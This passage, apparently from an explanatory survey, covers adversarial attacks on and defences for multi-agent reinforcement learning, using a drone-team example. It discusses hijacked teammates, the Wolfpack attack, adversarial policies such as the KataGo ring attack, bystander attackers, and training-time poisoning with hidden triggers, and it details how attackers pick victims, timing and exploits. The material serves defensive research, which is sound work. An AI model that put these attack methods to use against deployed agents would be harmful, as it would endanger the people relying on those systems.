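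$$Q_i(s,\bar a,b_i)=R(s,\bar a)+\gamma\,\max_{\pi}\min_{\hat\pi}\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,\bar a)\sum_{\theta}b'_i(\theta)\sum_{\bar a'}\bar\pi(\bar a'|\theta)\,Q_i(s',\bar a',b'_i).$$

The joint action $\bar a$ contains the actions the agents actually took, including any hostile ones. For each possible assignment of types $\theta$, $\bar\pi$ combines the loyal agents' policy $\pi$ with the attacker's policy $\hat\pi$. The equation averages over who might be hostile, using $b'_i$, the agent's updated belief at the next step.

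Suppose A and B play two rounds of the Rely/Guard game without discounting, and A starts with a suspicion of 0.1. If A Relies and B helps, A earns 10, its suspicion falls to zero, and it Relies again for a total of 20. If B sabotages, A earns nothing in the first round, becomes certain that B is hostile, and Guards in the second round for 4. A's average total is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4 = 18.4. An agent that Relied twice regardless of what B did would average 18. The extra 0.4 is the value of what A learns in the first round.

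Li and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly leads to a single solution, because each repetition multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, seven repetitions cut the error by more than half. The proof assumes exact Bayesian updates and a finite number of states, actions and beliefs. A belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so a designer would have to round beliefs to a finite set of values to meet the last condition.

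**Training both sides.** The team and the attacker learn from the same episodes by following two gradients:

$$\nabla J_{\text{team}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta^i)\,\nabla\log\pi(a^i|H^i,b^i)\,Q_i\big],$$

$$\nabla J_{\text{attacker}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\theta^i\,\nabla\log\hat\pi(\hat a^i|H^i,\theta)\,Q_i\big].$$

The factor $1-\theta^i$ removes a hostile agent's actions from the team's training, since the team didn't choose them. The factor $-\theta^i$ makes the attacker learn only from the hostile agent, with the sign of the return reversed.

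EIR-MAPPO updates the attacker faster than the team, which is called two-timescale training, so that the team trains against something close to the best attack on its current policy. If both sides learned at the same speed, the team could keep adapting to attacks that the attacker no longer uses. Li and colleagues first tried giving the attacker a higher learning rate, but this could make the attacker's learning unstable, so in the experiments they updated the attacker in every round of training and the team only in every fifth or tenth round.

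Li and colleagues' convergence theorem requires the team's learning rate to become negligible compared with the attacker's, every combination of state, action and type to occur infinitely often, and a globally stable equilibrium to exist. Their experiments kept the learning rates and the ratio of updates fixed, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the policies they trained, although they argue that updating the attacker more often is consistent with their proof. They describe a guarantee for a finite amount of training, without restrictive assumptions, as an open problem.

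The theorem that favours ex interim over ex ante policies in the long run assumes that beliefs converge to the truth, which is not guaranteed for a trained network. The network has learned to recognise the attackers in its simulator, so it might mistake a saboteur that behaves differently for a loyal teammate.

Li and colleagues tested the defence on the two-state game of Han and colleagues, a food-gathering task for four agents, and a StarCraft battle in which four marines fight three. For each environment, they trained five versions of the team, froze them, and trained a new attacker against each agent in turn, which makes 20 attacks in an environment with four agents. The comparison included a method trained against false observations, ordinary MAPPO, M3DDPG, and two variants of EIR-MAPPO, one with no belief and one that received the true types.

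Under attack, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest possible return in each environment (50 in the two-state game, 1.0 in food gathering and 20 in StarCraft). It did as well as the variant given the identities of hostile agents, which suggests that the learned belief was good enough for these tasks. Without an attack, it performed about as well as ordinary MAPPO. Across a wider range of disturbances, including false observations and teammates that act randomly, its average reward exceeded that of the earlier methods by 5.8% in the two-state game, 5.9% in food gathering and 25.5% in StarCraft.

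In the StarCraft battles, the belief helped agents coordinate despite a hostile teammate. A hostile marine moving down the map lured two M3DDPG agents away from the fight, leaving a third to face three enemies. Agents without a belief sometimes learned to retreat from enemy fire, but they split their own fire between two enemies. In one battle, the hostile marine advanced as if to help, so two marines at half health retreated to let it take over, and the enemy killed a weaker marine they had left exposed. With EIR-MAPPO, weak marines retreated while a healthy one shielded them, and the team concentrated its fire.

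These tests restricted the hostile agent in ways that matter for drones. Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the food-gathering task because a hostile agent could otherwise cause a permanent deadlock by standing in the way. In the StarCraft test, a marine can't shoot its own side. The results therefore show that a team can learn to avoid being misled by a hostile member, but they are much weaker evidence that it can handle one that rams its neighbours. The largest team had only four members, so the belief network never had to identify a saboteur among many agents.

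### When the attacker has a limited number of attacks

A hijacker may control a drone for only a few seconds before an operator notices. The ROMANCE method (Yuan et al., 2023) assumes an attacker that can alter the team's actions on at most $K$ steps of an episode. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes this attacker as seeing the state, the actions the agents have just chosen and the number of attacks it has left.

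The best defence can depend on $K$, the number of attacks the saboteur can make. In five rounds of the Rely/Guard game, the saboteur can limit a team that always Relies to $10(5-K)$ points and a team that always Guards to $30-2K$. Always Relying therefore scores more when $K$ is 2 or less, and always Guarding scores more when $K$ is 3 or more.

| Sabotaged rounds allowed | Always Rely | Always Guard |
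|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 28 |
| 2 | 30 | 26 |
| 3 | 20 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |

A designer who prepares for unlimited attacks would choose Guard and give up 12 guaranteed points if the saboteur can attack only once. A designer who prepares for two attacks would choose Rely and lose 4 guaranteed points if there turn out to be three.

For small problems, a designer can calculate the best policy by treating the number of remaining attacks, $k$, as part of the state:

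$$V_k(s)=\max_a\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[R+V_k(S')\,\big|\,s,a\big],\;\min_{\tilde a}\mathbb{E}\big[R+V_{k-1}(S')\,\big|\,s,\tilde a\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value if the attacker waits. The second is the value if it replaces the team's action $a$ with one of the altered versions $\tilde a$, leaving one fewer attack for later. When $k$ is zero, only the first term remains. Including $k$ in the state solves the problem a budget caused for Sun and Wang's theorem, because the attacker's choice at one step no longer restricts its choices in other states.

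But this calculation assumes that the team knows $k$. In the Rely/Guard game, A can count the sabotaged rounds. A real drone may not be able to tell an attack from a gust of wind, and it doesn't know the original budget.

The same attacker model covers some equipment faults. If an actuator can jam for at most three steps, a policy that withstands any three attacks will also withstand the jam, as long as the attacker could have chosen the same wrong actions. The guarantee may be stricter than necessary, because faults aren't timed to do the most damage.

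ROMANCE learns its defence from simulated attackers. If the attacker is fixed, the game is still a Dec-POMDP and an ordinary algorithm can learn to play it well, but the resulting policy may fail against a different attacker. Earlier methods trained a single attacker alongside the policy, or drew attackers at random from a group. ROMANCE uses an evolutionary procedure to produce a group of attackers that are both harmful and different from one another.

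*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the two parts of the attackers' objective. One part rewards them for reducing the team's return. The other keeps them from becoming alike by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between probability distributions. For two attackers, the divergence is zero if they always behave in the same way and one bit if they never choose the same action. Without the second part, all the attackers might learn to hijack the same drone at the same moment, and the team would learn little more from ten attackers than from one.

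*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared ROMANCE with ordinary training on six StarCraft maps. Each attacker in the group targeted one agent at a time and made it take the action that its own value function rated lowest. Against evolved attackers that the team hadn't met in training, ROMANCE won 87.5% of battles on average, compared with 69.6% for ordinary training. Without an attack, ROMANCE won 97.0% and ordinary training won 98.7%, a difference within the variation between training runs. The paper proposes a competing defence, but it used the settings published by ROMANCE's developers.

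### When the attacker goes after the helpers

If every simulated attack hits only one agent, the others can learn to compensate. A StarCraft team learns to heal the unit under attack or move in front of it, and a drone team might learn to send a neighbour to finish an abandoned block. The Wolfpack attack targets this response by disrupting one agent first and then the agents most likely to help it.

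The first victim is random. The attacker makes it take the action that most reduces $Q_{\text{tot}}$, the critic's estimate of the team's return. It then has to predict who will help. For this, it calculates how a learning step that tried to make up for the loss would change each teammate's action scores, from $Q_j$ to $\tilde Q_j$. After turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, it measures the size of the change:

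$$D_j=\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(Q_j)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde Q_j)\big).$$

The attacker next targets the $m$ teammates with the largest $D_j$. In the main experiments, it disrupted them for three steps, so a full attack lasted four. The attacker could launch a full attack once or twice per battle, depending on the map.

The attacker also plans when to begin. A transformer network predicts how the battle will develop, and the attacker uses the predictions to estimate how much $Q_{\text{tot}}$ would drop if the attack started at each of 20 steps, beginning with the current one. The larger the estimated drop for the current step compared with the others, the more likely the attack is to start now. A temperature parameter controls how strongly the attacker favours the steps with the largest drops. Suppose the estimated drop is 3 now and 1 at each of the 19 later steps. With a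 temperature of 0.5, the attack starts now with a probability of 74%. With a temperature of 10, the probability is 6%, close to the 5% that random timing would give.

The matching defence, WALL, trains the team while this attacker is active. It needs no new kind of policy and works with QMIX and other value-factorisation methods. Each policy in the six-map comparison started as an ordinary QMIX policy and trained for another three million steps. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over five training runs.

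| Team | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, Wolfpack | WALL, Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines | 99.2 | 31.0 | 90.8 |
| Three stalkers | 99.2 | 84.4 | 99.8 |
| Five mixed units | 98.0 | 39.8 | 92.2 |
| Eight marines | 97.6 | 11.4 | 83.6 |
| Nine mixed units | 99.1 | 59.2 | 98.8 |
| Ten mixed units | 99.2 | 10.4 | 95.0 |
| Average | 98.7 | 39.4 | 93.4 |

WALL also won 99.4% of battles without an attack, so its robustness didn't reduce ordinary performance. ROMANCE won only 59.1% under the Wolfpack attack. But the harm varied a lot between maps. With three stalkers, ordinary training did better against the Wolfpack attack than against the evolved attackers, against which it won 72.4% of battles.

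The attack is strong partly because its budget counts each attacked step once, however many agents the attacker disrupts. With three follow-up victims, a four-step attack changes up to ten actions, while an attacker limited to one agent changes at most four over the same steps. Two teams reported to withstand eight attacked steps may therefore have faced very different amounts of interference.

The attack's effect depends on which teammates are attacked and when, as well as how many. Choosing the same number of follow-up victims and the times of attack at random did less damage and produced a less robust defence. Choosing the teammates nearest to the first victim was also less effective than choosing those with the largest predicted response.

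Other experiments showed that the most harmful attacker isn't always the best one to train against. Choosing the most damaging first victim made the attack slightly stronger on one of two maps, but choosing the first victim at random generally produced a more robust team because the training situations were more varied. A very low temperature also reduced variety, since the team practised for attacks at only a few moments. With eight marines, training with three follow-up victims gave the best defence. With four, the task became so hard that learning deteriorated, as it had with large perturbations in M3DDPG.

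Unlike the attacker behind EIR-MAPPO, this one switches targets. If it hijacks drone 4 for one step and drones 1 and 3 for the next three, a belief that drone 4 is hostile is out of date almost immediately. The belief may even cause harm, because the other drones would keep avoiding a partner that had returned to normal. It helps if the team doesn't depend on any particular helper. In one battle, the attacker disrupted the first WALL unit at step 6 and its likely helpers from steps 7 to 9, and units outside the attacked group moved in to protect them.

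*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, continues this shift from single agents to the interaction between them. It uses ROMANCE and WALL as comparisons. Another of its comparison attacks represents simple malfunctions. With a probability of 30%, it picks one agent at random and forces it to take a random legal action. If the attack made this draw at every step, each of five drones would malfunction 6% of the time. A drone that had just malfunctioned would be no more likely than the others to do so next, so the team would gain nothing by trying to identify a faulty drone. It would do better to keep the drones far enough apart to tolerate one wrong move by any of them.

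### Limiting how far teammates can influence one another

All of the defences so far depend on simulated attackers, and the number of cases grows quickly with the size of the team. If up to three of twenty drones may be hostile, there are 1,351 possible combinations of loyal and hostile drones, and each can attack in many ways. A different approach simulates no attacker at all. It trains the team to cooperate but discourages each agent from making its actions depend too strongly on what it has observed:

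$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi,\nu_0)-\lambda\sum_i I(H_i;A_i).$$

The first term is the return without attack. The mutual information $I(H_i;A_i)$ measures how much agent $i$'s history of observations and actions reveals about its next action. It is zero if the agent's choice of action does not depend on that history. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

A hostile teammate can influence a loyal drone's choices only through what that drone observes. The less the choices depend on the history, the less the saboteur can gain by staging a misleading one. If $p_i$ gives the overall frequency of agent $i$'s actions, the mutual information is

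$$I(H_i;A_i)=\mathbb{E}_{H_i}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot|H_i)\,\big\|\,p_i\big)\big].$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the average total-variation distance between the agent's behaviour after a particular history and its overall behaviour is then at most $\sqrt{I/2}$.

Suppose drone 2 has to turn away from its neighbour, which is equally often on its way left or right. A correct turn earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. A hijacked neighbour feints to one side and then flies to the other, so the turn that looks correct is wrong. If $x$ is the probability that drone 2 makes the turn that looks correct, it earns $10x$ with a loyal neighbour and $10(1-x)$ with a hijacked one. The best $x$ under the penalty is

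$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10/\lambda}}.$$

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Probability of the apparently correct turn | Loyal neighbour | Hijacked neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

With $\lambda=5$, the mutual information is 0.33 nats. Drone 2's behaviour after either history is 0.38 away from its overall average, just inside the limit of 0.40 from Pinsker's inequality. Its action probabilities differ by 0.76 between the two histories, so the feint can take away at most 7.6 of the 10 points, which is exactly the difference between 8.8 and 1.2. Over a longer flight, such a bound weakens in the same way as the smoothness bound did for false observations.

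In this example, every point gained when a neighbour is hijacked means a point lost when it isn't. The trade-off may be better in other tasks, for instance if the drones react to many details that have little effect on their return. But the penalty doesn't distinguish reactions to teammates from reactions to the surroundings. A drone's history also contains its view of chimneys and power lines, so a large penalty would make it less reliable at avoiding them.

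The limit on influence also averages over the histories that occur in training. Suppose a drone always leaves the formation when it sees one particular manoeuvre, which occurs on one step in a thousand, and never leaves otherwise. This rule adds only 0.008 to the mutual information, so a moderate penalty would hardly discourage it. A saboteur who discovered the rule could perform the manoeuvre at every step. Attackers trained to look for such weaknesses are more likely to expose the rule before deployment.

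The penalty also doesn't reduce the harm that a hijacked drone causes through its own actions. If drone 4 abandons its district, another drone has to photograph it. A team trained with EIR-MAPPO or WALL can learn to notice the gap and send a replacement, but the penalty discourages this kind of reaction to a teammate's behaviour.

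## What defences follow when the attacker is an opponent or a bystander?

The rival drone from the first section harms the team while flying only where it is allowed. A policy trained to make a victim fail through such ordinary actions is called an adversarial policy. As with a hijacked teammate, repairing messages and smoothing observations offer little protection, so the designer has to train the team to respond well to whatever the rival does, including moves that no sensible competitor would try.

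### An opponent that wins by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that such attackers can beat agents trained to withstand opponents. The attacker controls one player in a two-player game. It can watch the victim act any number of times but has no access to the victim's network. Because the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as in Li and colleagues' model. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

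The games involved simulated robots. In one, a runner tried to get past a blocker, and in another, a kicker took penalties against a goalkeeper. Two more were sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, while the victims had trained for at least 680 million by self-play, in which agents train against current or earlier versions of each other.

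The attacking blocker stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal one. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1%, so strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the result.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The table shows how often the blocker won.

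| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacking blocker | 86% | 1% |

The attack therefore works through what the runner observes. Hiding the blocker from the runner is an extreme version of the previous section's penalty on influence, and it has the same drawback, because the runner does much worse against a normal blocker. On these figures, hiding the blocker helps on average only if more than about 27% of blockers are attackers. Even that assumes the attackers don't retrain against a runner that can't see them.

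The attack was less reliable in humanoid sumo, where a player loses by falling. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the attacker did worse than normal opponents. The attack did poorly in four-legged sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what they observe. Victims observed 24 of the attacker's joint positions in humanoid sumo and 15 in the four-legged version. However, a four-legged body is also harder to topple, which may explain some or all of the difference.

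The obvious defence is to continue training the victim against the attacker. This cut the attacking blocker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of blocker reduced the forgetting, although the normal blocker still won 57% of the time. When the researchers ran the attack again on the retrained runners, the new attackers learned to trip the runner by lying in its way, and won at least as often as the original had. Retraining had apparently stopped attacks that rely on confusion alone, but the runner was no safer overall.

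### The attack on KataGo

These robots were clumsy, and more skilled agents might not have shared their weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights. It learns from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and when it plans ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training starts against early, weak versions of KataGo, because an attacker that loses every game learns little.

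One attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Repeating the training against this patched version produced a completely different attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

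The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it, but people can learn the ring attack and use it themselves. A Go expert on the research team studied the game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The attacker itself won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs it had never faced in training. Keeping a program private therefore gives limited protection if its weaknesses resemble those of a public one.

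Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. It still lost 72% of 50 games to the attacker with ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### Three defences for Go

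Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer introduced one defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made ring positions, and later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. For another defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

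The last defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

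In the table, the first three results come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
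| Ring positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

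Training on ring positions made KataGo almost immune to the original attack, but not to variants with a differently shaped ring. Human players find the variants much alike and equally easy to avoid. In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where it would have to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Finding this attack took about 6% of the computing power used to train that version of KataGo.

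The nine rounds of training helped more. KataGo learned to beat each attacker in the series more than 95% of the time, and a separately trained attacker rarely won once KataGo used 4,096 visits. But the attacker from the last round, which had trained for longer than the earlier ones, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Testing with only the separately trained attacker would therefore have made the defence look successful.

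The vision transformer program played at the level of top human professionals when given enough search, yet it lost to the same kind of attack, so the convolutional network cannot be the sole cause of the weakness. It lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attacker takes little computing power compared with finding a new attack. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. They therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a defender can train against many more of them. Another proposal is to keep updating the program while people try to exploit it, since all the attacks above relied on a frozen victim that the attacker could play against thousands of times.

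### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play seems a natural defence, since each side should learn to exploit the other's mistakes and correct its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has the highest possible worst-case value. Another policy's exploitability is the amount by which its worst-case value falls short of this, which for a single episode is the same as Sun and Wang's security regret. A policy's result against any attacker gives a lower bound on its exploitability, because the worst attacker does at least as much harm. If two perfect Go players drew their colours at random, each would win half of the games. Undefended KataGo won 3% of its games against the ring attack at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points.

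Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium. Real programs, however, learn from the positions that arise in their own games. Suppose a policy misplays a position that comes up in one self-play game in 10,000, and the mistake always loses the game. An attacker that can steer every game into this position wins every time, but correcting the mistake would raise the policy's win rate in self-play by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training provides only a weak signal to correct it.

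The training games can even reinforce the mistake. If neither copy of KataGo can capture a ring, the ring survives, and the result trains both copies to rate rings as safe. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness because an opponent with the same strength and approach to the game may discourage exploration. The two copies can settle into a local equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change of strategy, even though a very different strategy would win. Gleave and colleagues started their attackers from random networks, which made the attackers more likely to find such a strategy.

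Training only against stronger and stronger opponents does not help either. The ring attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the ring attacker. A training scheme that ranked opponents by general strength would discard the ring attacker as too weak. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, which may make the agent more robust but takes more computing power.

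### An attacker with partial control

So far, the attacker has had full control of its player. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider one that meets resistance, such as a hijacker competing with a drone's own autopilot. At each step, the attacker gets control with probability $\epsilon_\pi$, and otherwise the drone behaves as usual:

$$\pi_{\text{mixed}}(\cdot|s)=(1-\epsilon_\pi)\,\pi_{\text{normal}}(\cdot|s)+\epsilon_\pi\,\pi_{\text{attack}}(\cdot|s).$$

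The value $\epsilon_\pi=1$ gives the attacker full control, as in the work of Gleave and colleagues, and $\epsilon_\pi=0$ means no attack.

This budget limits both the damage and the visible traces of the attack. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's value changes by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Let $d(s)$ be the share of time, discounted like the rewards, that the game spends in state $s$. The attack changes these shares by at most

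$$\sum_s|d_{\text{mixed}}(s)-d_{\text{normal}}(s)|\le\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

With 2% control and a discount factor of 0.9, the victim can lose at most 4 of a possible 10 points, and the difference in states is at most 0.36 out of a maximum of 2. Like the bound for smooth policies, these bounds become useless over long tasks.

The attacker can therefore accept less control in exchange for being harder to detect. In simulated sumo, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker with 20% control won as often as one with full control, but changed the distribution of the victim's observations much less. The bound guarantees that low control causes only a small change in the states, but a small change can also occur under high control, so a designer can't conclude from an uneventful flight log that nobody had much control.

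Rare actions can also be conspicuous. Suppose a courier drone never turns towards other aircraft unless a hijacker makes it do so. With a 2% chance of control at each step, a hijacker who turns the drone at every opportunity does so at least once in 87% of 100-step flights, and a single turn reveals the attack. The attacker in this model also cannot save its control for the decisive moment. Covering an attacker that can requires a budget of 1, as with the jammer that waits until two drones fly close together.

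### Letting the attacker learn faster

Like EIR-MAPPO, the defence against compromised teammates, Liu and colleagues' defence uses two-timescale training, in which the attacker learns faster than the victim. The difference in speed matters because two sides that adapt equally fast can end up cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who keep switching to the best reply to each other's last move cycle through the same moves, and each remains completely exploitable.

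Now suppose the attacker finds its best reply first, and the victim changes only slightly in response. If the victim plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker's best reply is paper, which beats rock and loses to scissors. The victim then loses 0.3 points per round on average. If it shifts 0.05 of its probability from rock to scissors, its worst average loss falls to 0.2. Further small steps bring the victim close to equal probabilities, where no opponent can gain an advantage.

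Finding a full best reply before every update takes a lot of compute in large games. A version that needs less compute updates both sides at every step but gives the attacker a much higher learning rate.

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite number of updates, $T$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}W(\pi_t)\ge\max_\pi W(\pi)-\delta.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the victim's policy after $t$ updates, and $W$ is its worst-case value against attackers with the assumed degree of control. The guarantee applies to the average over training, so the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the run. With full best replies, halving the permitted gap $\delta$ takes about four times as many updates. In the version that needs less computation, halving $\delta$ requires dividing the attacker's learning rate by 16 and the victim's by 256.

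The theorem assumes policies that see the full state and store a separate probability for every action in every state, which neural networks don't do. It also requires a limit on how much more often play visits a state than episodes start there. Go training that starts every game from an empty board violates this condition, because play reaches positions where no game starts. In a simulator, the designer can start episodes from many states. KataGo's developer did this on a small scale by starting games from ring positions, but only from those that people thought to include.

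In simulated sumo, Liu and colleagues froze the trained victims and trained new attackers against them. The table shows the attackers' scores, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Attacker's control | No defence | Defence trained for this degree of control |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The defence also did better than ordinary self-play and than adversarial training in which both sides learned at the same speed. Victims trained for the wrong degree of control did worse than those in the table, but still better than undefended ones. Each new attacker trained for 20 million steps, and the Go experiments suggest that a longer or more varied search could find stronger attackers.

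### When the attacker is a bystander

An equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum return against a direct opponent, but not necessarily against everyone else in the environment. Gleave and colleagues studied only games with directly opposed interests because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity. In driving, for example, someone who wants to cause a pile-up can usually do so, however well the others drive.

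Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers that take no part in the victims' task. These neutral agents see only part of the environment and don't know the victims' rewards, but they learn at the end of each episode whether the victims succeeded. A recurrent network $M$ divides the final result $R$ into a reward for each step by minimising

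$$\Big(R-\sum_t M_t\Big)^2,$$

where $M_t$ is the network's estimate at step $t$. The result is zero if the victims succeed and large if they fail. This tells the neutral agents which moments probably contributed to a failure, so they don't have to learn from the final result alone.

The table shows how often the victims succeeded in four StarCraft battles and two driving simulations.

| Victims' task | No attack | With hostile neutral agents |
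|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The results don't show how much of the harm comes from confusion and how much from obstruction. A neutral car can brake in front of the victim, and better training may not help if there is no room to avoid it. Hiding the neutral agents from the victims, as Gleave and colleagues did with the blocker, would help separate the two effects.

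Peng and colleagues also tested several defences. On one StarCraft map, retraining the victims against three fixed neutral agents raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. The victims had the same problem as the runner that could no longer play well against a normal blocker. CAMP, a defence designed for manipulated inputs, left the single marine with a win rate of only 6%, which is unsurprising because the marine's observations were accurate.

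PATROL, a form of adversarial training for two-player games with opposed interests, did much better. With it, the marine won 82% of battles under attack and 98% of battles without an attack. After the attackers retrained and their number changed, it won 38%. That is well above the 4% without a defence, but a designer can rarely know in advance how many bystanders there will be.

A drone team could add a fixed rule to its training, such as keeping 20 metres away from any unknown aircraft. The rule would make collisions less likely, but a rival that knew it could hover beside the warehouse and keep the whole team away.

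## What defences follow when the attacker acts during training?

The attackers in the previous sections faced policies that designers had trained on honest rewards and data. An attacker who can interfere with training influences what the policy becomes, and doesn't need to be anywhere near the drones when they fly. The defender then has to protect the learning procedure instead of a finished policy. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a procedure that turns training data into a policy, $D$ the honest data, and $\mathcal{U}(D)$ all the data sets that the attacker could make from it. The max-min formula becomes

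$$\max_{\mathcal{L}}\;\min_{D'\in\,\mathcal{U}(D)}\;J\big(\mathcal{L}(D'),\nu_0\big).$$

The idle attacker $\nu_0$ appears because nobody interferes during the flight. Hidden triggers are an exception, since someone has to set them off later.

| What the attacker corrupts | Example for the drone team |
|---|---|
| Rewards | The log counts a near miss as a newly photographed block |
| Actions | Drone 3 chooses to climb but the attacker makes it descend, so it learns the wrong effect of climbing |
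| A data set | Someone edits old flight records before training starts |
| Shared parameters | Drone 4 sends its teammates false network weights |
| The finished policy's response to a hidden trigger | The drones fly normally until one of them sees a particular pattern on a roof |

These categories overlap because an attacker can plant a hidden trigger by corrupting rewards or data. Replacing an action during training differs from hijacking a trained drone because most of the harm comes from what the agents learn from the false result.

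### Steering a team that is still learning

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn while they act. The attacker sits between the agents and the environment, where it can change actions and rewards. It wants the agents to settle on a target joint policy it has chosen. Liu and Lai count how often an agent departs from the target, and they measure the attacker's interference as the number of changed actions plus the total size of the changes to rewards. They call an attack efficient and successful if both quantities grow more slowly than the number of training steps, so that the attacker interferes with an ever smaller share of training.

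To keep the attack cost that low, the attacker has to leave the agents alone when they follow the target policy and can only make the alternatives look worse. Liu and Lai prove that this is impossible in some games for an attacker who can change only actions, and in some games for one who can change only rewards, even if the attacker knows the whole game. In these games, the target policy gives some agent the worst expected reward available, so nothing the attacker does to the alternatives can make the target attractive. The proofs cover attacks that depend only on the current situation and keep average rewards within their normal range, since values outside it would be easy to notice.

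Changing only actions is enough if, in every state and at every step, some joint action leaves all the agents worse off than the target policy does. Changing only rewards is enough if the target actions pay well compared with the spread of rewards. With $H$ steps in an episode, agent $i$'s average reward for the target action at step $h$ has to satisfy

$$R_{i,h}\ge\eta+(H-h)\,\Delta_R,$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards and $\eta$ is a positive margin. The attacker needs this room because a departure from the target could lead to better rewards at each of the remaining steps. In a five-step task with rewards between 0.6 and 0.7, the target action has to pay at least $0.4+\eta$ at the first step, which is easy to satisfy. If rewards range from 0 to 1, it would have to pay more than 4, which is impossible.

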